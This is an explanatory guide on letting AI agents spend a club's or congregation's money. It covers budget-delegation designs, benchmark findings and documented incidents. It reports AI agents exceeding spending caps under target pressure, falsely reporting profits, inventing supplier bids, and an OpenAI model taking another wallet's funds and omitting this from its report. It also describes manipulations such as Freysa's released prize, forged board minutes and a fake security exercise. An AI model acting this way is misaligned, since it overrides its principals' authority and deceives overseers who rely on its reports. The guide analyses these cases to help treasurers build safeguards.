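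These ceilings can only fall as agents delegate, and each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. If the ceilings were in dollars, an agent that had spent $940 of its $1,000 could leave a sub-agent at most $60. Muruaga proves that the potential damage never increases down a chain of agents. But the proof only compares each agent with the one above it, so it does not rule out two sub-agents of the same parent each spending the same $60. Preventing that would require reserving a separate amount for each sub-agent or counting their spending toward a shared total.

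Muruaga's software also keeps separate records for each session, and it did not stop an attack he split across two sessions. A spending total kept this way would reset to zero whenever someone restarted the agent.

### What is in use

| Design | Sub-agent's budget | Software | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESP | Comes out of the parent's remaining budget | Open-source toolkit | 208 software tests, and a planned experiment without results yet |
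| AIP | A ceiling on each token, with no running total | Open-source versions in two programming languages | Rejected all 600 attempted attacks, none of which tested cumulative spending |
| Bounded Agents | Ceilings that can only fall, with the parent's use carried over | Open-source reference version | Gave the expected result in 99 delegation scenarios, plus tests on synthetic attacks |
| Zhu and Wang | Moves from parent to sub-agent, and stays reserved if a payment is uncertain | Research prototype | Automated checks of the design and simulated crashes |

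All four designs exist as code, but none of the papers reports using them in production. The tests mostly show that the software follows its own rules, so they don't establish how well it would work with real shops and banks.

Agents already make payments through simpler systems. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) compares four agent payment protocols, including AP2, and finds that x402 has by far the most traffic. With x402, a website quotes the agent a price and provides the service once the agent has paid. x402 handles individual payments, so an organization needs a wallet or another product to set an overall budget. Card limits are also in use, and they suit a club that buys from ordinary shops better.

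### One card and one account

A small organization can avoid most of these problems by putting all of its agents' spending on one card. It could open a separate bank account for agent purchases, deposit $1,000, and attach a card with a $1,000 monthly limit. The card company then counts every charge toward that limit, regardless of which shop, session or sub-agent it comes from. The account balance acts as a second limit if the treasurer turns off overdrafts and automatic transfers from the main account.

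Only the lead agent should have the card. Sub-agents can compare prices and send back shopping lists, and the lead agent can place the orders one at a time. If the sub-agents had the card number too, the card's limit would still hold, but the catering agent could spend the money meant for the bus. If a club prefers separate cards, their limits should add up to no more than the whole budget.

After a timeout, the agent should look for a confirmation email and a pending charge, and not order again without asking. A pending charge suggests that the shop received the order, but a missing charge doesn't prove that it didn't. Until someone knows whether the order went through, the agent should treat the money as spent. The treasurer can leave a toner order until the next day, but should call the bus company right away if the trip is on Saturday.

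A card limit won't catch a duplicate or split order if enough money is left to pay for it. At the end of the month, the treasurer can sort the bank transactions by shop and look for repeated amounts, or for several payments within a few days that are each just under the approval threshold.

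## What experiments show about agents, budgets and instructions

A card limit caps how much an agent can lose, but the treasurer still has to decide how much of the shopping to leave to the agent's judgment. In 2026, researchers tested whether agents stay within budgets, notice early that a job will cost too much, and follow spending rules when breaking them would help meet a target. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated shops and companies, although Anthropic had a model run a small shop in its office.

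### Computing costs and purchases

Researchers use the word "budget" for two things, which *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the internal and external budgets. The internal budget covers the tokens an agent uses, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an agent comparing paper plates adds to the bill even if it doesn't buy any. The external budget covers what the agent's actions commit, such as money, time and stock.

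A spending mandate mainly covers the external budget, so experiments on tokens are only indirect evidence about purchases. An agent that wastes tokens may still be careful with a church's money, and the reverse is also possible.

### "No more than," "between" and "around"

The most useful results for anyone writing a mandate come from *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. They gave agents 291 shopping tasks, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. The agents searched a saved catalog of more than four million products, plus 5,171 takeout and local stores, and had five or six coupons for each task. The researchers tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 22 configurations. The agents proposed baskets but did not buy anything.

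For each task, the researchers first found a suitable basket and calculated its lowest price after coupons and delivery. They set a range of about 15% on either side of that price and rounded it outward. The request then stated the budget in one of three ways. For a basket costing 298.14 yuan, the three versions would be:

| Budget in the request | Totals that count as correct | Share of answers that complied, all tasks of this type |
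|---|---|---|
| No more than 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 85% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 87% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 49% |

The last two versions accept the same totals. A formula assigned the wordings to tasks more or less at random, so the gap between 87% and 49% probably comes from the wording. The total was below the range in 36% of the answers to "around" requests, so the agents seem to have often read "around 300" as "300 at most."

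Most people take "around $200" to include amounts somewhat above $200. When Li and colleagues asked 35 people what they would accept as "about" a given amount, the median answers were 17% below and 13% above, or $166 to $226 for $200. A treasurer who writes "around $200" may therefore expect the agent to pay $212 for a pavilion, while the agent looks for something under $200.

The researchers counted underspending as a failure, though many treasurers would welcome it, because a much cheaper basket may contain worse products or too few of them. The budget figures alone don't show how often that was the case. It is better for a mandate to state both the maximum and what the money has to buy, such as "lunch for 30 people, no more than $200 including tax and delivery." A minimum price would be a poor substitute for describing the purchase, because the agent could meet it by adding things nobody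 needs.

Even with a plain maximum, about 15% of answers failed. A few contained no usable basket, but most of the others probably cost too much, and some of these may have been arithmetic mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, goods worth 150 yuan qualify for 20 yuan off, then 10% off the remaining 130, and delivery adds 5, for a total of 122. An agent that took off the 10% first would calculate a total of 120, and could exceed a 120-yuan limit by mistake. A card with that limit would decline the charge whatever the reason for the mistake.

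The effect of extended reasoning varied widely by model. It raised GPT-5.5's compliance with budgets from 62% to 86% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 75% to 63%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also had the best overall result, completing 61.2% of tasks without any mistakes. The model may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to create the tasks.

Agents also had trouble with long lists of requirements. They failed only about 5% to 7% of individual requirements, but the average task had more than ten. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, with independent errors, will meet all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The most common errors were in how items fit together, and the next most common were in quantities. A treasurer checking a cart for the fellowship hall should make sure that the lids fit the cups and that there are enough of both.

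The agents' summaries were a poor substitute for the shop's own total. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 95% of answers reported every price, discount and final amount correctly.

### Noticing early that the money will run out

A card limit stops an agent only when the money is nearly gone, and by then the agent may have bought things that are useless without something it can no longer afford. Suppose an agent has $1,000 for a youth retreat and spends $600 on a bus and food before finding that the cheapest campsite costs $500. Every payment was within the limit, but the remaining $400 won't cover a place to sleep. A careful buyer would have checked the price of campsites before paying for the bus.

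Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can make this kind of forecast. They used GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four types of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require several searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse. Only the warehouse task involved money. Agents managed the warehouse's stock over 24 simulated weeks while tracking costs, time and storage space.

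The researchers let each agent work without a budget and recorded what it used. They then replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or mark the task as impossible.

Task success and budget awareness had a correlation of only about 0.35, which would account for about 12% of the variation (0.35²). On the search questions, Opus had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The 0.35 figure is a rough guide, because the paper attaches it to the accuracy of the ranges in one place and to predictions of success in another. Still, the agent that finds a treasurer the best products may not be the best at predicting the bill.

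On all four types of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These late warnings still had some value. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes called a task impossible when they would have finished it. But the researchers asked for a forecast at every step, and an agent in ordinary use may not produce one without being asked.

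The warehouse results suggest a simpler approach to money. The models' ranges contained the true remaining figure between 17% and 50% of the time. For costs, a simple projection was often about as accurate as the models' estimates:

remaining cost = (spent so far ÷ steps completed) × total steps − spent so far

If a food pantry has spent $300 in the first three months of a year-long program, the formula predicts another $900. A spreadsheet can do this every week and warn the treasurer when the projected total exceeds the budget.

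The formula would not have helped with the retreat, where the costs come as a few large payments. For a job like that, the mandate could require the agent to price every part before paying for any, and to book the campsite first.

The experiment measured forecasts, so it can't show whether the agents would have overspent a fixed sum. Most of the evidence for late warnings also comes from tokens.

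### More money did not lead to better choices

Treasurers sometimes raise a limit to give a buyer more room for judgment. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use that extra room well. The researchers, from the software company Atlassian, wrote 304 tasks in which each action had a price in invented units. A keyword search cost 18 units, a deep research tool 260, and asking a person 520. Some questions could be answered with a keyword search, while others required the deep research tool.

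Three of the seven agents worked directly with this price list, and they gave a correct answer within budget in only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. The other four agents answered more questions correctly, but they saw different prices, so their results don't show how they would manage these costs.

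Wu and colleagues then changed the budgets. On 115 questions that required deep research, GPT-5.4 needed about 322 units to reach the answer. With a budget of 202, it never used the research tool, which was reasonable because the budget was too small. With 370 units it used the tool once, and with 644 it used it three times. It kept its spending low mostly by giving up early.

Gemini, by contrast, spent more when it had a larger budget, even on questions that needed only a cheap search. When the researchers raised its budget from 90 units to 480 on 72 such questions, its average spending rose from 116 to 248, and its use of deep research rose from 1.4% of questions to 19.4%.

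These agents were buying research rather than picnic supplies, and each attempted a question only once at each budget. Still, the results are a reason not to set a $400 limit for a picnic that should cost $200, because the agent might spend more without improving the picnic. A low bill also wouldn't prove that the agent had shopped well.

### Training agents to respect a budget

Developers may be able to train models to manage budgets better. In October 2026, researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford published a comparison of ways to do this, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026). They trained two small Qwen3.5 models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model toward behavior that scores well. They showed the agents their total and remaining budgets at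 every step.

The researchers compared 11 ways of scoring an attempt. Three of them show how much the choice matters:

| Scoring rule | Job done within budget | Job not done, within budget | Job done, but over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0 | Falls gradually from 1 as the overspending grows |

With Gate-Neg, an agent scores higher by leaving a job undone than by exceeding the budget. Most boards would want this from an agent that can't get the $212 pavilion for $200. With Linear-Mag, paying the $212 could score almost as well as staying within the budget, depending on how steep the penalty is. The agent might learn that small overruns are worthwhile.

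Penalties for overspending substantially improved both compliance and success within budget, including for budgets the models had not seen in training. Gate-Neg's fixed penalty generally led to the best compliance, while a smoother penalty that began only above the budget most often led to the highest success rate within budget. A developer may therefore have to accept fewer completed jobs to get better compliance.

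Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each resource, and their budgets were in tokens, calls to other software, and steps, not money. An agent that has learned to save steps may not have learned to protect the youth fund, and a treasurer usually can't find out how a commercial model's developer scored overspending during training.

### When a target conflicts with a limit

In the experiments described so far, the agents had little to gain from breaking a rule. Other researchers have given agents targets that are hard to meet within the rules. Small organizations also set such targets, for example when a committee tells its agent that the gala has to sell out.

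The spending rules in *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in teams of AI agents at companies, come closest to a club's. Its agents handled customer complaints and could approve up to $20 in compensation themselves, but compensation was capped at $40 a quarter. Ten models each went through six simulated quarters with five customer contacts, half of them under mild pressure to meet performance targets and half under strong pressure, with warnings from a manager.

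Violations occurred in 70% of the simulated quarters under mild pressure and 87% under strong pressure. Compensation averaged $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure, both above the $40 cap. Under mild pressure, an average of 3.7 agents made payments each quarter, which works out to about $17 per agent. Individual payments could therefore fall within the $20 limit while their total exceeded the cap.

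The agents often had the information they needed. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 simulated quarters, and in 33 of these the agent that crossed it could already see the earlier total. Only six had searched the policy, and only one acknowledged the cap. The extra compensation didn't help the agents meet their service goals, since they met 7.3% of them at both levels of pressure.

Violations were so common under mild pressure that pressure can't be the whole explanation. The agents also seem to have paid little attention to a cap that nothing enforced. A treasurer should put the cumulative budget in the agent's instructions, not only in a policy document, and have a card limit or software enforce it.

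*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) isolates the effect of pressure better. In one simulation, agents set wages under a cost target that became harder to meet every ten rounds. The final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid the illegal wage and three refused. No violations occurred in a matched comparison without the tightening target. The violations began abruptly once the target became impossible to meet legally, so an agent's good record under an easy target may be a poor guide to its behavior under a hard one.

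Pressure can affect what agents report as well as what they spend. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models acted as a company's financial manager under threat of dismissal if losses continued. All four reported the results correctly in two profitable years, so they could do the arithmetic. In the three years with losses, all four sometimes reported a false profit to the board.

An AI agent can earn high profits while behaving badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a simulated vending business while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. In a similar experiment covered by the Harvard Gazette (2026), 20 models made shortsighted and biased decisions, much as people do.

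Other results are more encouraging. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee businesses, and when the researchers asked them only to maximize profit, none traded with or messaged its rival. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear link between an agent's falling revenue and misleading messages, but the estimate was very imprecise. Over a three-day period, falling revenue could have cut the odds of such messages by about 70% or more than doubled them. Falling revenue is also a weaker form of pressure than an order to meet an impossible target.

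Compliance also depends on the model. *Business Arena* (2026) fined agents that traded without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The fines may have helped the stronger models comply, because violations reduced their profits, but a club's agent loses nothing when it overspends.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) simulated a financial firm with 38 employees, outsourced IT and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. The experiment varied whether the firm's rules were written into the agent's configuration, and the paper concludes that how an organization deploys its agent, not the model's capability, determines compliance. The agent handled client data and did not spend money, but the advice is easy to apply to budgets. A treasurer can write the mandate into the agent's settings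 in an afternoon, and can also choose a strong model.

### False information in ordinary records

An agent under no pressure can still make a bad payment if it believes something false. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on 41 typical employee requests and gave them access to ten common business products. The researchers placed something in each request or in the company's data that could lead the agent into misconduct, such as a false record. In one case, an employee asked for a summary of a customer's support ticket that contained a false comment about a credit. An agent that repeated the false credit in its summary committed a violation.

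Even the models with the fewest violations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, committed them in 22% to 24% of the runs they answered. Some tasks contained no false record, so these figures don't measure how often false records fooled the agents. The tasks also involved general office work, not shopping. But the models are recent, and their results don't support trusting an agent to recognize every false statement in its email.

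A similar mistake could make a person's approval of payments a less reliable safeguard. Suppose a supplier claims on an invoice that the club still owes $80 from last year, and the agent includes this in its request to the treasurer. Because the treasurer reads about the debt in the agent's words, they may assume the agent has checked it. A payment request should therefore include the source of each claim and a link to the original order.

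### Which decisions to leave to the agent

An agent can reasonably use the purpose of its mandate to choose among purchases the mandate already allows. In 84% of tasks, the best configuration in the JD.com experiment chose products that met every requirement. An enforced spending limit caps the cost of an agent's mistakes.

It is riskier to rely on the agent to recognize when it should stop and ask. The asymmetric rule lets agents narrow what they buy when they have doubts, but the agents in these experiments often became doubtful late or overlooked the relevant rule. The mandate should therefore also include triggers that ordinary software can check, such as a payment to a new payee, or spending that reaches half the budget, which would send a message to the treasurer.

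These experiments don't support letting an agent exceed a limit because it thinks the purpose justifies it, and an agent that overlooks a $40 cap is a poor choice to decide when a $200 cap shouldn't apply. However, the simulated agents broke rules to meet a target, while paying $212 for the pavilion would serve the congregation, so the results can't show how often an agent would correctly identify a justified exception.

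None of these tests used a real organization's mandate, so a club should test the agent on its own mandate before giving it a card. The treasurer could give the agent 20 requests from last year, but no payment access, and compare its carts with what the volunteers bought. A few of the requests should exceed the limit or involve a restricted fund. Twenty correct answers would be encouraging, but an agent that makes a mistake 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. With 60 requests, an agent with a 5% error rate would have a similar chance of a perfect score.

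## What has gone wrong when agents could spend

A trial run on last year's requests would show whether an agent makes sensible routine purchases, such as paper plates, but it probably wouldn't include a corrupted record, forged board minutes or a prepaid wallet that refills itself. All of these have cost somebody money. Most of the documented cases involve companies, programmers or cryptocurrency traders, and several of the bills were for computing rather than goods. A treasurer can still learn from them, because the missing control is usually one that a club could adopt.

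### No ceiling on the bill

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes a financial services company that gave an AI agent the task of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the company's billing databases. When the agent came to a corrupted record, the tool it used to format the record failed. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. Churchill (2026) retells the incident in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

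The average call cost about $3.33, and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. Software that checked a $500 budget before each call would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, probably within the first minute. Nobody could have approved or refused requests at that speed. Churchill recommends a cumulative budget together with a cap on how often the agent may call, and says an agent should stop and ask when it meets an error it can't resolve. A club could set a similar cap on orders, such as three a day.

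A budget would not have protected the live transactions. To protect them, the company needed to have the agent propose corrections and someone else apply them.

A prepaid balance does not cap total spending if it refills automatically. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for his AI coding sessions from a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jenkins looked at his phone over dinner and found that one weekend's session had cost him $1,000. He was directing the agent himself, not leaving it to run unattended. Many of his employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself.

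A prepaid balance limits spending only if automatic refill is off. Postage accounts and toll passes often have this setting, so a treasurer should check it before giving an agent the login.

Large companies have lost much more. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon's engineers are now building automatic caps on project spending. The failed job cost about 0.001% of Amazon's quarterly revenue, which is more than $180 billion. For a club that takes in $15,000 a quarter, the same share would be 15 cents, while a surprise like Jenkins's would take a fifteenth of its quarterly income.

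### Jobs that agents misjudged

In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent decided it needed five very large servers, with spare capacity in case one failed. It then ran its setup instructions repeatedly, creating duplicates of everything. AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894. People discussing the case estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

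The operator had set a deadline but, as far as InfoQ reports, no budget. Spare servers make a scan more likely to finish on time, so the agent could have thought it was serving the purpose of the job. An agent told only that the picnic must go ahead might likewise hire a tent, a second tent and a generator. The asymmetric rule doesn't prevent this if the mandate is as broad as "full access." The mandate has to include a price, and for an unfamiliar job the agent should report what it plans to buy before buying anything.

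A budget alert would have come too late, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. InfoQ recommends sending an alert when an agent starts a server, since the record of that launch appears within minutes. Before relying on any product's "budget," a treasurer should ask whether it blocks a payment or only sends a message afterward.

The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." The hobbyists banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part in their network.

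Agents that hold cryptocurrency can lose money faster, because nobody can reverse a transfer. In February 2026, a stranger on social media asked Lobstar Wilde, an experimental agent with its own wallet, for about $300 in cryptocurrency. The agent instead sent its holding of another token, which was worth roughly $250,000 on paper, but the recipient could sell it for only about $40,000. Its developer blamed a restart, after which the agent no longer remembered what its wallet held.

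The developer had let the agent send any amount of money to anyone. A per-transaction limit of $500 would have stopped the transfer if software outside the agent had enforced it and valued the tokens correctly. A rule that a person must approve the first payment to a new payee would also have stopped it.

### Manipulation and stolen access

In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message to try to get the money released, and most of each fee went into the fund. The sender of the 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing Freysa that its function for sending money was for receiving it.

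This was a game, and everyone who paid knew the rules, but it is still a good test of relying on an instruction alone, because the instruction was as clear as anyone could make it. An agent with a church's card would face fewer attempts, but a thief could still make 482 attempts by writing to many churches.

Attackers can reach an agent indirectly. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) mentions an agent that was hijacked with a one-cent transfer and turned into a channel for bank phishing. The report gives few details, but bank transfers often include a message from the sender, so an agent that reads a club's bank feed may also be reading text from strangers. Such an agent should be able to match transfers to invoices but not make payments.

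A payee list is less useful if anyone can open an account with an approved payee. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. The assistant copied confidential code to an account the testers controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so nothing blocked the transfer. No money moved in this test, but a club has the same problem if it approves an online marketplace or a payment app. A swindler can open an account there in minutes, so the list should name the particular seller.

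Thieves can also bypass the agent and steal the credentials it uses to pay. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers copied its access keys. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that should have cost less than $100 on a cheap model, but its keys gave access to every AI model on the service. Keys limited to the cheap model would have made the theft much less profitable. The agency is probably more like a club than the other victims are, because it is so small, and it had left the default settings in place, as most volunteers would.

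### Money that nobody had granted

On June 26, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and trying to get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network where transactions require a fee in test tokens that have little real-world value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. The model tried to get free tokens and failed. It then paid the fees from someone else's wallet, finished the task, and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

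*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the model's recorded reasoning, which considered whether it had permission and then concluded, "We can deploy!" Later reasoning considered whether this was ethical and justified it on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the tokens had no cash value.

According to OpenAI, the model treated its own judgment of how much harm the spending would do as a substitute for the wallet owner's consent. Harmless spending still requires permission. For example, a volunteer has no right to take $20 from the organ fund for parking, even if they return it the next morning.

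This is a warning about agents that act on the purpose of a mandate, because people want them to think about consequences. An agent choosing between two trays of sandwiches should ask who would be worse off with each one. The OpenAI model applied similar reasoning to a decision that belonged to the wallet's owner. Even if its arguments about low value and lack of use were correct, they gave it no authority to decide. The same arguments would also apply to much of what a small organization owns, such as $900 in the fund for an organ that the church has sold.

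The asymmetric rule would have forbidden the payment. Getting the code running was within the wording of the task, and paying a small fee with OpenAI's own money would arguably have been incidental to that, but no reading of the task allowed the model to spend a stranger's money. However, the rule also relies on an agent with doubts to ask, and this model resolved its doubts itself. An instruction to "ask if unsure" may fail in the same way, because the agent decides whether it is still unsure.

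A spending limit would not have helped either, because limits apply to the card or wallet that the principal provides, and the model used another one. A club could run into this if its agent works in the treasurer's web browser, where shops may have saved the treasurer's personal card. If the club's card were declined for a $212 order, the agent might use the personal card instead, reasoning that the treasurer will claim the money back. The charge would not appear on the club's bank statement.

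To prevent this, the treasurer should give the agent its own browser profile and its own shop accounts, with only the agent's card saved in them. The treasurer should also be suspicious when an agent completes a purchase it didn't have the money for.

The tokens were almost worthless, and the model gave that as a reason for spending them, so it might have refused to spend real money. But most of a club's purchases are small, and an agent that excuses small amounts could excuse nearly all of them.

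OpenAI responded by blocking models from the internet during similar tests. It also extended its monitoring to all model activity, with immediate alerts to security staff if a model goes online without permission. Neither measure depends on the model making better judgments. A shopping agent needs the internet, so a club can copy only the second measure, for example by having the bank text the treasurer about every charge.

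### Shops run with real money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of an agent trading with real money. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

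Claudius lost money mainly by agreeing to employees' requests. It granted discounts when they asked for them in the office chat. After someone pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end discounts, but offered them again within days. Its largest single loss came from metal cubes, a novelty employees had requested, which it sold for less than it had paid. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

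A spending limit would not have prevented these losses, because they were mostly money Claudius should have collected but didn't. A club that lets an agent sell tickets or T-shirts needs a minimum price for each item as well as a cap on spending.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop and lost money in far fewer weeks. Claudius now had a system that showed what each item had cost. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, and Anthropic considered such procedures among the most useful changes. Anthropic also changed the models and tools, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much the procedures contributed. They are still the cheapest of these changes for a small organization, which could require its agent to attach the seller's current price and delivery date to every order.

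Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. This is another reason not to count an agent as the second person in a dual approval.

The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom and lost hundreds of dollars, as Joanna Stern reported in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Reporters talked the agent into buying a PlayStation 5 and giving it away with the rest of its stock. After Andon Labs added the chief executive agent, one reporter presented forged board minutes suspending that agent's power to approve spending. The agents accepted the minutes and gave things away again.

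Clubs do change spending authority by recording a vote in their minutes, so fake minutes could easily fool an agent that follows the board's decisions. The agent should not accept a new limit from a document someone sends it. Instead, an officer should check the minutes with the secretary and then change the limit in the card's settings.

### How the problems came to light

| Case | Loss | What revealed it | A control that would have stopped or reduced it |
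|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Not stated in Churchill's account | A budget checked before each call |
| Jenkins's coding wallet | $1,000 | He looked at his usage during dinner | No automatic refill |
| DN42 scan | $6,531, later $1,894 | A card charge a day later | A block on large servers |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | The charge itself | Keys that work for one cheap model |
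| OpenAI's research model | Test tokens of little value | An audit three months later | No access to outside accounts |
| Anthropic's first shop | More than $200 | Researchers followed the accounts | Minimum prices based on cost |

Where it is known how the problem was discovered, people learned of it from a bill, a dashboard or an audit, not from a warning by the agent. The three-month delay at OpenAI is the most worrying, because the model's report gave no reason to look further. A treasurer who reads only an agent's summaries could take just as long to notice a problem.

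Having another AI model read the reports would not fully solve the problem. According to Forlini, on October 6 a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Nonprofits, clubs and congregations

There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI agent misspending the money of an ordinary nonprofit, club or congregation. The closest cases each differ in an important way.

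In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to access AI services. They used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). METR was not paying for the credits, which may help explain the delay, since there was no charge for a bookkeeper to notice. No agent decided to spend anything here, but the case shows that even a nonprofit with technical staff can overlook unusual activity. Donated credits and gift card balances need a monthly check too, although they don't appear on a bank statement.

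Agents have also raised money for charities without an incident of this kind. In AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, several agents with their own computers and a shared group chat raised about $2,000 over a month in spring 2025, most of it for Helen Keller International and the rest for Malaria Consortium. Donors gave through an online fundraising page, so the agents never held the money, and the experiment did not test how they would have spent it. The same arrangement is sensible for a club that wants an agent's help with an appeal.

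The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that agents are safe with a congregation's money. Mercury's agent cards are only a few months old, and few small organizations can have used such products for long. A church that loses $300 to a duplicate order has no duty to announce it and may not want its donors to read about it. Some organizations won't know about a loss because nobody has compared the agent's purchases with the bank statement.

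Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the public cases, because nobody knows how many agents could spend or what share of failures people report. Suppose 10,000 clubs use agents for a year and five failures reach the news. If half of all failures become public, there were ten, and the rate is 0.1%. If only one in a hundred does, there were 500, and the rate is 5%. The five news reports are consistent with both rates, though a treasurer might accept only the lower one.

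Large or funny losses, such as a $50,000 loop or a free PlayStation, also attract more attention than routine losses or successful purchases. This could make agents seem more dangerous than they are, although unreported losses could have the opposite effect.

Even a developer's own list is incomplete at any given time. Forlini reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026. Most of these dated from May and June, and the company found or published them only months afterward, so a count in early July would have missed nearly all of them. The page covers all kinds of misconduct, and the wallet case is a rare example involving a payment.

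A club can collect better figures on its own agent. Each month, the treasurer could record the number of purchases the agent made, charges the card declined, and items somebody had to return or correct. Declined charges are particularly useful because they show when the agent tried to exceed its limit, without the club losing any money. After a year, the board would know how often the agent makes mistakes with the club's purchases, and clubs in the same denomination or federation could combine their figures.

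## Who bears the loss when an agent spends wrongly

If an agent orders the wrong thing, the treasurer's best remedy is usually to return it. But some purchases can't be returned, such as T-shirts printed with a club's name. The loss could then fall on the organization, the company that provides the agent, the shop or the card issuer.

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the shop can show that the order came through the user's account. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects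 the charge to the instruction.

The user may have connected the agent to the shop account weeks earlier. The shop's software accepts the order because the agent's access is valid. The shop never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Luitel lists five things that a verifiable record needs:

- a link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task, which others can check
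- limits specific to that task
- a way to match the transaction across the companies' records, such as a reference number that travels with each request
- a check of the limits before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

With all five requirements met, the shop's software would have refused the order, and the user would have received a receipt explaining why. AP2's signed mandates meet some of these requirements. But Luitel points out that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it.

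Until such records are common, a treasurer should save a copy of the instruction, the agent's reply and the order confirmation on the day of the purchase. A dispute may start months later, after somebody has deleted the chat.

### Why the shop may keep the money

Suppose a hiking club's treasurer asks an agent to find 20 T-shirts for less than $30 each, and tells it not to buy them. The agent orders them anyway at $28 each, for a total of $560. It had no actual authority to buy them, but the shop may still be able to hold the club to the order through apparent authority.

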